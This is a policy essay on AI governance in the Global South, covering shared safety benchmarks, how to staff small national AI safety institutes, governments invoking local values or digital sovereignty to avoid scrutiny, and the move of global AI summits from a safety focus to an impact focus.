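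One objection is that whoever writes the 60 shared questions also chooses the framing. If British and American institutes wrote them all, countries with little money might run the shared part and never their own. *Contextualising AI governance frameworks for the Global Majority* (Subramanian, Dash and Yadav, 2026) reports that speakers at a policy dialogue in India made a similar complaint, that experts often develop benchmarks in isolation and then impose them everywhere. The speakers also asked for shared norms and common safety thresholds, which governments can't apply without comparable results. Each country could propose some of the shared questions and strike out any that make no sense there, as the prompt about T. S. Eliot's copyright made no sense in Canada.

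A wholly local test is enough for a hospital that only wants to choose between two models. Developers need questions shared across local tests, because they have to decide which language to fix first. A government also needs them if it wants to know whether its citizens are getting a less safe product than people elsewhere.

### Too many small bodies

Every organisation needs a few people to manage it and deal with ministers, however little research it does. Suppose six neighbouring countries have 24 people between them who could work on AI safety. Each organisation needs three people for management, and a team of five can test one new model a month.

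- **Six national bodies of four people.** Each has one tester left after management, so none can field a full team, and together they test no models.
- **One regional body of 24.** It has 21 testers, enough for four teams, and tests four models a month.
- **A regional body of 18, with one person left in each country.** It has 15 testers and tests three models a month.

The last arrangement covers one fewer model a month but has someone in each capital who can collect complaints and explain the results. Real teams are less rigid than these, and four people can do useful work, but each team still has fixed overhead.

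The evidence that this happens in AI safety is mostly indirect. Abungu and colleagues write that AI expertise and money are scarce in the Global South while other priorities are endless, and that, to their knowledge, no regulator there had investigated the use of AI. That last claim seems too strong, since Brazil's data protection authority had ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI. Rich countries are short of qualified people too. When Australia announced its new regulator, the head of the Australian Computer Society asked where the qualified staff were in the plan.

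The speakers at the Indian dialogue recommended assessments for each country and national expert oversight bodies, which would add to the duplication. Supporters of a regional African institute have tried to avoid this, but one large body may be slow, and few of its staff will speak any given language. If its main donor leaves, six countries lose their testing at once.

Small bodies can also share methods without merging. The Shanghai AI Laboratory, for instance, used the British institute's free testing software. If six national teams shared one set of questions and one grading guide, and agreed on who tests which model, they would waste much less effort than if each started from nothing.

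### Local values as a shield

Officials often decide which values count as local, and they may prefer the ones that protect them. China's rules for generative AI, in force since August 2023, for example, require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid output that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. A chatbot that accurately described how soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 would probably break these rules. The rules also cover some harms that people almost anywhere would want to prevent, such as discrimination, but they stop citizens from using a chatbot to examine what their government has done. As Amartya Sen did with "Asian values", one can ask who chose these values from among all those that people in the country hold.

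Governments can use appeals to development or sovereignty to avoid scrutiny. Abba Omar of South Africa's Mapungubwe Institute for Strategic Reflection writes in Business Day that the G20's AI task force affirmed in November 2025 that each jurisdiction must regulate AI under its own laws, a principle known as "digital sovereignty". A government could use that principle to make a foreign supplier open its system to inspection, but also to refuse to explain what its own cameras are for.

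Some governments have a motive to defend AI surveillance as a local value. Abungu and colleagues cite warnings about the use of AI to monitor journalists, politicians and activists in Uganda and Zimbabwe, although they don't say that officials there defended it this way. Speakers at the Indian dialogue, who were sympathetic to local frameworks, also worried that asserting sovereignty over AI can undermine cooperation between countries.

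Dropping local values from research would not solve this, because governments can give other reasons for withholding information. Australia accepted all 18 recommendations from its review of the Medicare breach but did not release the full report. The prime minister suggested that national security was the reason, which may be true, but outsiders can't check.

It is more useful to look at whom a rule restrains. Suppose a ministry says its AI policy is based on community. The policy restrains the ministry if it lets villagers demand to know why a computer stopped somebody's benefits, but it restrains the villagers if it only forbids chatbots to insult public institutions. Researchers can check this from the text of a rule and records of who has used it, without deciding whether the officials are sincere.

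### From "safety" to "impact"

Britain hosted the first global AI summit in November 2023 and called it the AI Safety Summit. South Korea added innovation to the theme in May 2024, France held an AI Action Summit in February 2025, and India held an AI Impact Summit in February 2026. These changes can be interpreted in two very different ways.

On one view, more of the world has joined the discussion and brought its own priorities. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2024 that many leaders saw inclusion as a crucial first step, because AI might otherwise entrench global inequality. Encode Justice adds that when more countries help to write agreements, the agreements are more legitimate and companies have fewer places to escape the rules. The Indian summit's declaration emphasised that all of humanity should share in AI's benefits. Omar points to a practical result, a programme launched at the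 summit to gather evidence on AI in health care in Africa and Asia, with money from the Wellcome Trust and the Gates and Novo Nordisk foundations.

In the other account, severe risks have slipped down the agenda. The declaration from the first summit warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". At the Paris summit, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he was there to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the meeting a missed opportunity. Omar's own article shows how this can look from a participating country. His advice to South Africa covers partnerships, biased systems, health research and national law, but doesn't mention losing control of AI or the use of AI to make weapons.

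Both stories could be true without the first having caused the second. France and the United States did at least as much as India to shift attention towards investment and growth. Brazil, India, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda had all signed the 2023 declaration, so their governments were willing to discuss catastrophic risk when the host put it on the agenda. The subject did not disappear either, since the second *International AI Safety Report* came out shortly before the Indian summit.

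Wider participation may still have drawbacks. GovAI's *The Case for Including the Global South in AI Governance Discussions*, written before the first summit, gives two reasons why rich countries might prefer to talk mainly among themselves: small, similar groups agree faster, and only a few countries produce the most advanced AI. But Australia, which doesn't produce such AI, still had to deal with what an American company's agent did.

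The summits' titles are poor evidence of what anyone does about severe risk. A better comparison would list the promises about dangerous capabilities made at each summit and record who kept them. Seoul would do well on the number of promises, because leading AI companies signed safety commitments there, but less well on how many they kept. Cross-border reporting of AI incidents, which the speakers at the Indian dialogue requested, would be a good test for a future summit because it deals with a severe risk and would help countries that build no frontier models. If the reports had a deadline, a ministry in Dhaka or Nairobi might not have to wait 83 days to hear about an intruder.
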